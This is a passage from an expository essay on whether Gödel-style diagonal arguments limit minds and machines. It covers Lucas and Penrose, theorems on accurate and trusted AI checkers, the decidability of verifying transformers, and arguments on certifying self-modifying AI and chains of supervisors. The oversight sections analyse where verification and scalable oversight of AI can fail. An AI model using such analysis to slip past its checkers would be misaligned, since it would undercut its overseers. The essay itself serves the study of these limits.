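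Penrose (1996) replied that Chalmers had considered too wide a range of Ada's beliefs. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose had considered only her beliefs about statements that a certain computation never stops. He described an imaginary believer that asserts such a statement if and only if it is true. This believer can privately reflect that all its assertions are true without creating a contradiction. No computation could generate the believer's assertions, so the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" is not about a computation, and the believer never has to assert or deny it. Penrose compared this restriction on beliefs to the way mathematicians avoid paradox by not reasoning about the set of all sets.

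He was right that some forms of certainty about one's own soundness involve no contradiction. But his imaginary believer can recognize every computation that never stops, so the believer is not a machine. The example therefore shows that a being with powers beyond any computer's could trust itself completely. The dispute is over whether mathematicians are such beings. A mechanist can accept the restriction and still deny that mathematicians are entitled to this certainty.

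Penrose considered the denial implausible, because the whole point of a proof is to make people believe the result. But a mathematician can believe each theorem she has proved and still doubt that every argument she would ever find convincing is correct. Penrose's argument requires certainty that all such arguments are correct, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

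The philosopher C. H. Whiteley wrote one of the first replies to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He did not maintain that mechanism is true, but he didn't think that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. The trick also works on people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example:

"Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he is inconsistent, because he is asserting that he can't consistently do what he is doing. If he is consistent, he can't assert it, and it is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it because it isn't about them. They are in the same position towards Lucas as Lucas is towards a machine, yet nobody would conclude that they have a power of insight that he lacks.

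A Gödel sentence is a statement of ordinary arithmetic, whereas Whiteley's sentence depends on the vaguer idea of asserting something consistently, and one might dismiss it as a relative of the liar paradox. Lucas might also see that Whiteley's sentence is true and keep quiet. If we change "assert" to "believe", he can't do this, and the sentence becomes much like Chalmers's N. Whiteley's sentence shows that someone can fail to assert a truth that others can assert and still have a mind as good as theirs. It doesn't prove that people are machines, or that they have Gödel sentences in the strict sense.

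### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent theorem combines the two families of arguments. It concerns a checker that examines programs, as the containment argument does, and people who can prove what the checker can't, as Lucas claimed they could. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which they revised in 2026, define their three terms as follows:

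- An AI system is accurate if every answer it gives is right. It may always answer "don't know" instead.
- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Let A be a system that says whether programs are "well-behaved", which means that they stop on every input. In the simplest version of the proof, A always finishes and makes no random choices. The proof uses a program much like the contrarian Q:

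```
program Ask():
    if A(Ask) returns "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        return 0
```

As with Q, if A answered "well-behaved", the answer would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it. Ask therefore stops, and A can only answer "don't know". But people who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can follow the same steps and prove that Ask is well-behaved. They have solved a problem that A cannot, so A lacks human-level reasoning.

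The full proof doesn't require A to finish or to avoid random choices. It uses a program that takes two inputs, another program P and a supposed record of A examining P. The program checks the record step by step. If the record is valid and ends with "well-behaved", the program runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different output from P's. If A is accurate, this program always stops, because it runs P only when A has certified P. But if A could certify this program too, someone could give the program its own text and the record of that certification, and its output would have to differ from itself. A therefore has no chance of certifying it, even if A makes random choices.

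Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always finishes and is itself harmless. They also prove a version with a time limit.

What they add to the argument about Q is the comparison with people, and it depends on trust. What the proof establishes without trust is a conditional:

If A is accurate, then Ask is well-behaved.

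A could prove this too. The people reach the unconditional conclusion by adding the premise that A is accurate, just as Lucas reached G(F) by adding the premise that F is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan call the assumption of accuracy and trust crucial. They distinguish their result from Lucas's and Penrose's by saying that theirs doesn't separate people from every AI system.

The theorem doesn't separate people from machines, because any person or program other than A can safely assume that A is accurate. For example, a second program, B, could search for proofs with "A is accurate" among its axioms. B can find the short proof above and correctly answer that Ask is well-behaved. It succeeds where A fails because Ask consults A and not B. If engineers added the same axiom to A, A could find the same proof, answer "well-behaved" and be wrong.

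A person in A's place would have the same problem. Suppose a program shows Ada its own text and the question "Will this program stop?" It loops forever if she answers yes, and stops if she gives any other answer or none within an hour. If Ada is accurate, she can't answer yes, so the program stops. Her colleagues, who trust her, can prove this. Ada can work it out too, but if she answers yes, the program will loop forever and her answer will be wrong. Ada therefore doesn't have human-level reasoning by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition.

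They answer three criticisms. The first is that the theorem concerns only a worst case. They reply that an accurate and trusted system may solve a vast number of interesting problems, but that knowing the limits is still important, as it was with Gödel and Turing. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that query an AI system about themselves may not be far-fetched once such systems are general-purpose. The second criticism is that engineers could train a new system, A′, to recognize Ask. They reply that there is then a new program that consults A′. The third is that human reasoning is limited and prone to error. They accept this, and claim only that people can solve some problems that the system can't, not that people are superior.

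The reply about A′ is correct, but someone who needs to know about Ask can still consult B. The theorem would matter more if engineers had to rely on one system to certify every program, including programs that call it.

### Checkers that are sometimes wrong

Few real checkers are perfectly accurate, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement, calibration. They allow both A and the programs it examines to make random choices. If A answers "halts" or "does not halt" with some probability p above zero, the program's true probability of that outcome must be within 0.25 of p. A may also abstain. They state that for every calibrated A that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it.

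The program consults A many times about whether the program itself halts, to estimate whether p, the probability that A answers "halts", is above or below one half. Unless p is exactly one half, the estimate has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The program loops forever if it estimates that p is above one half, and stops if it estimates that p is below.

| How often A answers "halts" (p) | Probability that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
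|---|---|---|
| more than half the time | at most 0.01 | no |
| exactly half the time | at most 0.1 | no |
| less than half the time, but sometimes | at least 0.99 | no |
| never | at least 0.99 | possibly |

If A is calibrated, it therefore never answers "halts", although the program almost certainly does halt. But the proof doesn't quite show that A always abstains, because it rules out only the answer "halts". Suppose A answers "does not halt" a fifth of the time and otherwise abstains. The program's true probability of running forever is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of 0.2, so A still meets the definition of calibrated. This gap in the proof matters little to the main result, because A still can't give the answer that people can prove by assuming A is calibrated.

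Extending a diagonal argument to a fallible checker requires a further argument, such as this theorem. The definition lets A make some mistakes, such as answering "halts" a quarter of the time about a program that never stops, but it limits A's errors on each program separately. Engineers more often measure an error rate over many programs, and forecasters usually call someone calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events they rate at 70 per cent happen. A checker that is right about 99 per cent of the programs people submit can meet these standards and still be badly wrong about the one program that calls it. The theorem doesn't limit how good such a checker can be.

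### A system that verifies its own consistency

All these arguments take for granted that a consistent system can't establish its own consistency. The logician Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that this is true only of one way of expressing consistency. He doesn't dispute Gödel's second theorem, which is about a particular sentence. For Peano arithmetic (PA), that sentence is Cons(PA):

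For every number x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1.

Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not, 2 is not, and so on. Logicians already knew that if PA is consistent, it proves each of these, since checking any particular number is a calculation. Artemov adds what he calls a selector proof, which has two parts: a computable procedure that constructs a PA proof of the statement about any given number n, and a single PA proof that the procedure always succeeds.

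The procedure finds the most complex formula in the derivation that n encodes. PA can't define truth for all arithmetical formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity. Using the definition for that formula's level, the procedure proves that every line of the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it isn't one of the lines.

PA can therefore prove that, for every x, there is a PA proof that x does not encode a contradiction. To derive Cons(PA) from this, PA would also need the principle that whatever it proves about such numbers is true. PA can't prove this principle in general, so the selector proof doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

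Artemov describes a much simpler selector that also passes the formal test. Given a number x, it checks whether x encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it records the calculation. If so, it derives the required statement from the contradiction. PA can prove that this always works, so the existence of a selector proof isn't by itself evidence of consistency. To exclude such cases, Artemov also requires a genuine mathematical argument behind the selector. He points out that logicians have to make a similar judgement about Gödel's theorem, because PA does prove some contrived sentences that resemble Cons(PA).

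Other logicians have studied which systems the method works for. Artemov credits Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire with observing that PA has no selector proof of consistency for any system that contains both PA and Cons(PA). He also cites work by Anton Freund, Fedor Pakhomov and Elijah Gadsby showing that PA does have such proofs for some systems slightly stronger than itself. Gadsby proved that if all the proofs a selector constructs use only a fixed, finite set of PA's axioms, PA can also prove the corresponding universal statement. By Gödel's theorem, a selector for PA's consistency must therefore use more and more axioms as the derivations become more complex. Cheng's paper states the second theorem in the usual way, with Cons as the canonical expression of consistency. These theorems don't settle whether the series expresses consistency equally well, which is a question about meaning.

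Artemov's result doesn't affect the mathematical step in Lucas's argument, which is about G(F), because PA still doesn't prove G(PA) or Cons(PA). So Artemov goes too far when he says that his result dismantles the argument of Lucas and Penrose because machines no longer have a blind spot about their own consistency. The argument still fails because of Putnam's objection. But Artemov's proof does weaken the impression that only a mind can have reasons to trust its own arithmetic. PA can prove of each derivation, by a uniform method, that it doesn't end in 0 = 1. A person who concludes from this that no derivation will ever end in 0 = 1 is relying on the premise that what PA proves is true.

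## Third check: is the idealized machine the real one?

Gödel's and Turing's theorems are about idealized systems with no limits on memory or time. Idealizing is often harmless. For example, we say that a pocket calculator can add, although it can't store a number with a million digits. To check whether the idealization matters in a diagonal argument, we can remove it and see how much of the conclusion still follows.

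### Everything a person could prove

A person who wrote down one theorem every second for eighty years would write down about 2.5 billion. All the theorems humanity will ever prove presumably also form a finite list, and a program that contains the list can print it. If mechanism is a thesis about what people actually prove, it is therefore trivially true. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such a list, because it concerns systems that contain all of the infinitely many theorems of basic arithmetic.

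Lucas and Penrose's argument depends on a claim about what people could prove in principle. Many logicians who discuss the argument say that this is their subject. Cheng, for example, considers only an idealized mind, without the limitations and defects of actual minds. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research project database, defines "absolutely provable" statements as those that an idealized mathematician could prove with unlimited time and cognitive resources.

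When we imagine a calculator with more memory, we know to keep its procedure for adding digits and carrying fixed. It is much less clear what to keep fixed when we imagine a mathematician who lives for a million years. She would probably adopt new axioms and abandon some old ones, and her choices might depend on whom she talked to. Feferman points out that Gödel believed in a definite universe of sets, whereas he himself finds even the totality of all sets of whole numbers "highly problematic". An idealized Gödel and an idealized Feferman might therefore accept different theorems. The argument needs "everything a person could prove" to name a definite set, and it does so only if the idealization settles such disagreements.

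Feferman's review of Penrose discusses a result that shows how much depends on the choice. Peano arithmetic can be extended by adding the axiom that it is consistent, then the axiom that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, all these systems are combined into one, and the process continues from there. A mathematician can't write out infinitely many steps, so she needs a program that generates them. Turing proved in 1939 that every true statement of the form "this computation never stops" is provable in some system built this way. In 1962 Feferman proved that adding a stronger type of axiom, roughly that whatever the previous system proves is true, eventually yields every truth of arithmetic.

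The difficulty is choosing the right route. Turing's proof uses the statement in question to construct the program for the route, which is legitimate only if the statement is true. Feferman agrees with Penrose that no algorithm can make all these choices in advance. An idealized mathematician who recognized every legitimate route would therefore surpass every machine, but one who followed only the routes on some computable list would be equivalent to a machine. Real mathematicians take a few steps and stop, which is consistent with both idealizations. Whoever picks one of them has decided whether the mind is a machine before applying Gödel's theorem.

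### Gödel's disjunction with its assumptions spelled out

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the philosopher Peter Koellner accepts the idealization to see what follows from it. He compares the mathematical output of an idealized mind with that of an idealized finite machine. He stresses that he does not consider this an adequate analysis of what it means to mechanize the mind.

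To prove anything about the idealized mind, we need some principles about what it can know. The usual ones include these:

- Whatever is knowable is true.
- If a statement is knowable, and it is knowable that it implies another, then the other is knowable too.
- If a statement is knowable, then it is knowable that it is knowable.

Together with basic facts about truth and arithmetic, such principles prove Gödel's disjunction, which says that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable. They do not prove either half on its own. If "knowable" simply means "true", then all three principles hold, the mind surpasses every machine, and no problem is absolutely unsolvable. But the principles are also compatible with Reinhardt's assumption that a machine produces everything knowable, which makes the first half false and the second true. Proving either half therefore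 requires a further assumption about people.

Penrose's second argument needs more than these principles, because Ada reasons about the truth of statements about her own reasoning. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that the argument requires notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences containing those same notions. The liar paradox arises in this situation, so such a system needs careful rules. He describes a natural system of this kind, DTK, and proves that Gödel's disjunction holds there too.

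### A computer with n bits of memory

The idealization is easier to remove for computers than for people. Suppose a computer has n bits of memory, counting everything that can change while it runs. It has at most 2^n states, and each state determines the next. If it runs for 2^n steps without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. We can therefore decide in principle whether it halts by running it for 2^n steps and seeing whether it stops.

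Take a machine with three bits, which can store a whole number from 0 to 7. At each step, it multiplies the number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8. It stops if it reaches 0. If it starts at 1, it goes to 4, 5 and 0, and stops. If it starts at 2, it goes to 7, 6, 3 and back to 2, so it never stops. These two runs include all eight states, so we have solved the halting problem for this machine.

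The method soon becomes useless as memory grows.

| Memory | Number of states | Time needed at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8 | 8 billionths of a second |
| 30 bits | about 1.1 billion | about a second |
| 64 bits | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585 years |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |
| 1 kilobyte (8,192 bits) | about 10^2466 | more than 10^2449 years |

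An ordinary laptop has millions of kilobytes.

The method also works in principle if the machine receives inputs while it runs. There may be infinitely many sequences of inputs, but they lead to at most 2^n states, so a checker can list every state the machine could reach and look for a forbidden one. The method fails for the railway software that Englert and colleagues described only because that software may use more memory for longer inputs.

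### Transformers with unlimited and limited precision

Researchers have recently worked out how transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, behave without the idealization. A transformer represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list by combining it with others, an operation called attention.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. They asked whether a program can always tell if a given transformer accepts at least one string. Many safety questions take this form. For example, suppose a transformer should reject every message in which a key is not followed by a value. To verify this, a checker has to establish that there is no rule-breaking message that the transformer accepts.

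In the idealized model, numbers can have any number of digits, and the question is undecidable. The proof uses a puzzle with a finite set of tiles and rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The player fills a staircase of any size, starting with one given tile and ending with another. No program can tell, for every such puzzle, whether it has a solution. For each puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues construct a transformer that accepts exactly the strings that spell out a solution. To compare a tile with its neighbour in the next row, the transformer has to calculate with positions in the string, which grow without limit.

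They then restricted the model in several ways.

| Restriction | Can a program always answer? | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | |
| number of digits grows very slowly with the length of the string | no | |
| strings up to a given length only | yes | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how one writes down the limit |
| fixed number of bits for each number, strings of any length | yes | NEXPTIME-hard, if the network may encode positions in any way |

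A problem is in NEXPTIME if a computer can confirm a positive answer in exponential time given the right hint, here a string that the transformer accepts. The worst-case time needed to solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

The last row is closest to real models, which store each value in a fixed number of bits. With b bits, a transformer has only 2^b different values, so it cannot distinguish all the parts of a very long string. Sälzer and colleagues show that one can cut some pieces out of such a string without changing whether the transformer accepts it. So if the transformer accepts any string, it accepts one below a computable length, and a checker can try all the strings up to that length.

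Their undecidability proof used a simplified type of attention, and they left open whether it extends to softmax attention, the type that language models use. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that it does, even for transformers with two layers and no information about the order of the symbols. Such a transformer can check whether the counts of different symbols solve a polynomial equation, so the question is as hard as solving Diophantine equations. This proof also needs numbers whose precision is not fixed in advance.

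Even with fixed precision, checking can be harder than the table suggests. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers in which each position attends to only one position, and may be restricted to earlier positions or to later ones. In the worst case, a checker needs memory exponential in the size of the network. They construct networks whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, although the shortest string they accept has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, because it has to record every value of a counter with 2^n binary digits. For n = 10, this is more than 10^308 symbols. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that practical tools exist for verifying feed-forward networks, but that transformers remain largely out of reach.

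Other architectures show a similar pattern. According to *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025), the corresponding question about state space models, an alternative to transformers, is undecidable in general but decidable under two practical restrictions. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title for low-precision networks that process graphs. If a transformer can write unlimited intermediate text before it answers, it can compute anything a Turing machine can, as Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025). Models in use can't write unlimited text, because developers set a maximum length.

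An undecidable problem may still be manageable in the cases people care about. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) worked with C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. One C-RASP program recognizes correctly matched brackets with four rules: it counts the opening brackets, counts the closing ones, checks that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones, and checks that the two counts are equal at the end. No program can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts a trivial set of strings. But Jiang and colleagues built a tool that looks for a simpler version of a given program and proves that both accept exactly the same strings, whatever their length. It succeeded for 15 of 18 test languages within 300 seconds. These programs are only a few lines long, so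 the result is not evidence that anyone could verify a large language model in the same way.

### When the infinite model is a good guide

A laptop is finite, but for most purposes it is more like a Turing machine than like the three-bit machine. A programmer who learns about the halting theorem is right to stop looking for a general halting checker, even though her computer has finitely many states. Trying every input is just as hopeless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^4699 texts that are 1,000 fragments long.

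Finite versions of undecidable problems also tend to be hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists classical examples, such as whether a Turing machine accepts any input within T steps. This problem is decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-complete when T is written in binary. Even very small machines can be difficult to analyze, such as the five-state Skelet #1.

The infinite model is a worse guide when the conclusion depends on what happens beyond every finite limit. A machine could produce any finite part of human mathematics, so Lucas's difference between minds and machines could appear only in the infinite whole, which nobody will ever observe. The containment argument depends less on the infinite model. Its theorem is not literally true of real hardware, but a checker that must settle every possible program by exhaustive search is still useless in practice.

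### From one finite system to all finite systems

In a paper from June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita tries to prove that finiteness doesn't help even in principle. He accepts that a checker can settle any question about one fixed finite system by exhaustive search. He objects to the proposal by Melo and colleagues to make alignment decidable by using machines that always halt. He argues that a self-modifying AI might turn into any finite system, and that engineers would therefore need a guarantee that covers every finite system.

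He bases this on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with specified relations between them, such as a list of airports and the direct flights between them. Anyone with the list can check whether the sentence "every airport has a flight to another one" is true of it. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can tell, for every sentence of this general type, whether it is true in all finite structures.

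The proof turns halting into a question about structures. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M. The objects in a structure stand for moments and cells of the tape. The sentence requires the first moment to show M's starting position, each later moment to follow from the previous one by M's rules, and some moment to show M stopping. If M stops after a thousand steps, a structure with about a thousand moments satisfies the sentence. If M never stops, no finite structure satisfies it. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if M runs forever.

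Each of these structures is finite, but their size has no limit, so the theorem still depends on the equivalent of an unlimited tape. An AI that never has more than n bits of memory can reach at most 2^n configurations, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not prevent a checker from examining them all. The theorem is also about all sentences, whereas engineers want to establish particular safety rules. Some sentences are easy to prove for all finite structures. For example, we can prove that every finite line of people has a last person, though an infinite line would not, without inspecting the lines one by one.

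Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one finite system may take far too long, and gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. The warning is fair, but his theorem about a fixed system concerns the worst case over all specifications of a certain type, and he says that not every specification is so hard. A chess player can often prove that a position is mate in two moves by looking at only a tiny fraction of those positions.

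### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. He proves that if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its successor has the same safety status, safe or unsafe. As he explains, this is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status. Like Rice's theorem, the result is about all programs, so it doesn't rule out answering the question for the one program a developer starts from.

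He then makes a stronger claim, that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the next change. His proof doesn't establish this because it also relies on unsafe programs, and his own example contradicts the claim. In the example, a program is "safe" if it returns an output for every input, and the change erases its output for every input except 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for all of them.

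The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it returns "harmless" on input 0, and its successor does on input 0 whatever the original did on input 1. We can't infer what the original does on input 1 from the fact that it is safe, and no algorithm can determine for every safe program whether its successor is safe. Developers could still determine this for a particular program by finding out what it does on input 1.

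Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour. Melo and colleagues proposed a filter that replaces any output a judge rejects, which suggests otherwise. Suppose an AI can rewrite everything except its filter and the judge. It can keep learning and changing its answers indefinitely, but every version keeps the filter, so every version satisfies the judge. This guarantee depends on how good the judge is and how well the filter is protected.

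In his discussion of containment methods, Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem may not apply if engineers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. He objects that this restriction sacrifices some of the system's ability to improve itself. That may well be true, but the size of the loss depends on the system and the restriction, and computability theory doesn't provide an estimate.

### Chains of supervisors

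If no simple checker can certify a self-modifying AI, a second AI might supervise it, a third might supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such a chain never produces an unconditional guarantee. His argument is aimed at scalable oversight, which is research on how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. He assumes that each supervisor can run any program and rewrites itself by a rule that sometimes makes a safe system unsafe. His theorem about self-modification then applies at every level, and in any finite chain nobody has certified the supervisor at the top.

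Engineers don't have to build supervisors like this, because they can give a supervisor a fixed program, which has no future versions to check. Gumbau Mezquita thinks that a supervisor must be as powerful as the AI it supervises, because a weaker one would detect only part of the AI's behaviour. But the checker in proof-carrying code can be much simpler than the programs it approves, because the producer has to supply the proof. People still have to trust the last checker in the chain, but this is more reasonable if it is a short program that many people have read than if it is another self-modifying AI. Supervision may also reduce risk without providing a guarantee.

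His remaining results are about checkers that judge a program only by a finite number of its outputs and approve it if all of these are correct. For every such checker, some programs pass every inspection but are unsafe on other inputs. This is a good reason not to treat a series of successful tests as proof of safety, but it doesn't apply to a checker that relies on a proof about the program's text. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that no universal theorem can show whether a particular AI will ever fail this way, and calls this an empirical question about that system.

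## Fourth check: how much time and memory does each side have?

A contrarian has to obtain a prediction of its own act before it acts. With unlimited time, it can do this by running the predictor, but with a deadline, it may run out of time before the predictor finishes. Diagonal arguments still apply to programs with deadlines, but their conclusions then specify how much time a checker would need to escape them.

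### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that programs with more time can answer questions that no program with less time can answer. To see why, take all the programs that answer "yes" or "no" to every input of n symbols within n² steps. List them as the rows of a table, with their texts as the columns. This program flips the diagonal:

```
program Flip(p):
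    let n be the length of p
    run p on its own text for n² steps
    if p has answered "yes":
        answer "no"
    otherwise:
        answer "yes"
```

Suppose some program in the table always gave the same answers as Flip. Given its own text, it would answer within n² steps, and Flip, given the same text, would give the opposite answer. So no program in the table can match Flip's answers on every input, whatever method it uses.

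Flip needs more than n² steps because, besides carrying out each of p's instructions, it has to look the instruction up and count the step. Even a crude version finishes within about n⁶ steps on long inputs. More careful constructions separate time limits that are much closer together, such as n² and n^2.1.

In the halting problem, no program computes the flipped row, but here one does, only more slowly than the programs in the table. Anyone willing to wait can therefore find out what Flip answers.

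The theorem shows that some questions need more time, and its proof constructs one for the purpose, but it doesn't show which everyday questions are hard. Showing that a particular task needs a certain amount of time requires a proof that no faster method exists, which is usually very difficult.

### Counting a language model's operations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) use the time hierarchy theorem to argue that language models must fail at many tasks. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sikka and Sikka estimate that a model performs about N² × d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is how many numbers represent each token. The count does not depend on what the input means. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations for every 17-token prompt they gave to one small model.

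They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They extend this to agents built from language models, and to agents that check other agents' work.

The time hierarchy theorem implies only that some tasks take more than N² × d operations, so Sikka and Sikka need a separate argument for each of their examples. One example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the method taught in school and fewer by faster methods. The prompt has to contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n². For n = 100, the school method needs a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million, even before multiplying by d. Counting operations therefore gives no reason to think that a model must get the product wrong, though it still might.

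Another example is listing every string of k tokens from a given vocabulary, which takes exponential time because the list is exponentially long. Asking how many such strings there are has a short answer, although Sikka and Sikka say that this also takes exponential time. With two tokens, for example, there are 2^10, or 1,024, strings of length ten.

The estimate of N² × d also covers only one step of a model's work. A model that writes a thousand tokens before answering performs about a thousand such steps, and an agent can write a program and run it. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because each step still takes little computation. That reason is weak, because every long computation is made of small steps. Their stronger reason is that developers cap how many tokens a model may write, and some tasks need far more. Whether the cap matters depends on the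 task and the number of tokens allowed.

Checking an answer can also take much less computation than finding it. To check whether C = A × B for n × n matrices, choose a random list r of n zeros and ones, and compare C × r with A × (B × r). This takes about 3n² multiplications, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. After 20 independent checks, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. An agent with too little time to multiply two large matrices may therefore have enough to check another agent's result. Sikka and Sikka's example of the shortest route through 20 cities is harder to check, since a checker without shortcuts would have to compare about 10^17 routes.

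### A checker with a million steps

Panigrahy and Sharan proved a version of their theorem about accuracy and trust for questions with a deadline. Let A be a checker that receives a program and a number T, and says whether the program stops within T steps. A makes no random choices and may answer "don't know". The proof uses a program that consults A about itself:

```
program Late():
    if A(Late, T) returns "does not stop within T steps":
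        stop
    otherwise:
        loop forever
```

Suppose A is accurate. Late stops only if A answers that Late does not stop within T steps. Since that answer is right, Late then stops only after more than T steps. If A gives any other answer, or none, Late never stops. Either way, Late does not stop within T steps, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, however large T is.

A cannot reach the same conclusion quickly. Let c be the number of steps Late takes besides running A. If A answers "does not stop within T steps" after t steps, Late stops after t + c steps. If t is less than T − c, Late stops before the deadline, so A is wrong. A can't answer "stops within T steps" either, because Late would then loop forever. An accurate A that runs for fewer than T − c steps must therefore answer "don't know".

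With a deadline of T = 1,000,000 steps and an overhead of c = 50, the boundary is at 999,950 steps. The table shows what would happen if A answered "does not stop within 1,000,000 steps" at various times.

| Steps A takes to answer | Step at which Late stops | Was A right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | no |
| 600,000 | 600,050 | no |
| 999,990 | 1,000,040 | yes |
| 3,000,000 | 3,000,050 | yes |

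A checker that can run past the deadline can answer the question by simulating Late for a million steps and reporting that it hasn't stopped. A can do this itself. The simulated Late spends its million steps running a simulated A, so it doesn't stop in that time. A then correctly reports this, and its answer remains correct because the real Late stops only after the deadline.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a result for programs that do stop in time. Suppose an accurate checker always finishes within 1,000,000 steps, and a program runs it to check whether the program itself stops within 1,000,050 steps. The program loops forever if the checker's answer is yes, and otherwise stops at once. The program therefore stops within 1,000,050 steps, but the checker can never give that answer. A slightly slower checker could run the program and confirm that it stops in time.

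The theorem about Late also applies to searching a map. Each state of a program becomes a point, with an arrow to the next state, and the question is whether a route leads from the start to a point where the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for some maps with T points, an accurate checker needs nearly T steps to establish that no route exists, although people who trust the checker have a short proof of this.

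These results are much less restrictive than the halting theorem, because a checker can avoid them by taking longer. If a program must finish within a second and its checker may take an hour, the program can't run the checker to the end and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

### Scriven's contrarian and the race to finish

In the 1960s, philosophers argued about the same race between a predictor and a contrarian. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, claimed that some choices are unpredictable in principle, even if the predictor has perfect knowledge and determinism is true. A person who hears a prediction can defy it, but the predictor can usually prevent this by keeping the prediction secret. Scriven argued that secrecy doesn't help if the person can work out the prediction for herself.

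His argument has three conditions:

- The person chooses rationally between at least two options and is able to take any of them.
- Proving the predictor wrong is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options.
- She knows all the predictor's data, and can work out everything they imply about her choice before she has to make it.

Suppose the data imply that she will turn left. She works this out and turns right, so the data implied something false. Scriven concluded that the data must either imply a false prediction or imply none at all. He thought this was worse for the predictor than having to keep a prediction secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

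Scriven pointed out that a programmer could easily build a computer that behaves this way. He also considered a second observer who watches both the predictor and the person. That observer can predict what the person will do, unless the person also wants to defeat the observer and knows what the observer knows. Even then, a person with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions. If she can only choose left or right, and one predictor says "left" and another says "right", one of them will be correct.

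Reversing its prediction does not help the predictor, because the person can work out the reversal too and act against the final prediction.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a different gap in 1966. The predictor's failure is significant only if the predictor has enough time to finish its calculation, and the person can be sure of falsifying the prediction only if she has enough time to repeat that calculation. But the predictor is trying to work out what she will do, which depends on her calculation, while she is trying to work out what the predictor will calculate, so the more time one of them has, the more the other needs.

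Suppose, for example, that each must simulate the other's entire calculation, and therefore needs at least ten steps more than the other has.

| Predictor's steps | Person's steps | Who finishes? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | the predictor | the prediction is right |
| 500 | 1,000 | the person | the predictor can only guess, and she can work out the guess and act against it |
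| 1,000 | 1,000 | neither | both have to guess |

They could not both finish in any row, because each would need ten steps more than the other. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish the Compatibility Premise, and argue that the phrase "both can do enough to finish" conceals it. The phrase may mean only that for any person, some predictor has enough time, and that for any predictor, some person has enough time. Scriven's argument requires a particular predictor and a particular person who each have enough time against the other.

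Lewis and Richardson had no reason to accept the premise that both sides could finish their calculations, and they thought Scriven's own argument was a good reason to reject it. If both could finish, a predictor would reach a false prediction despite having perfect data and making no errors.

They accepted this much of his conclusion:

For every predictor, there is a possible person whose choice it cannot predict.

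Scriven wanted a stronger one:

There is a possible person whose choice no predictor can predict.

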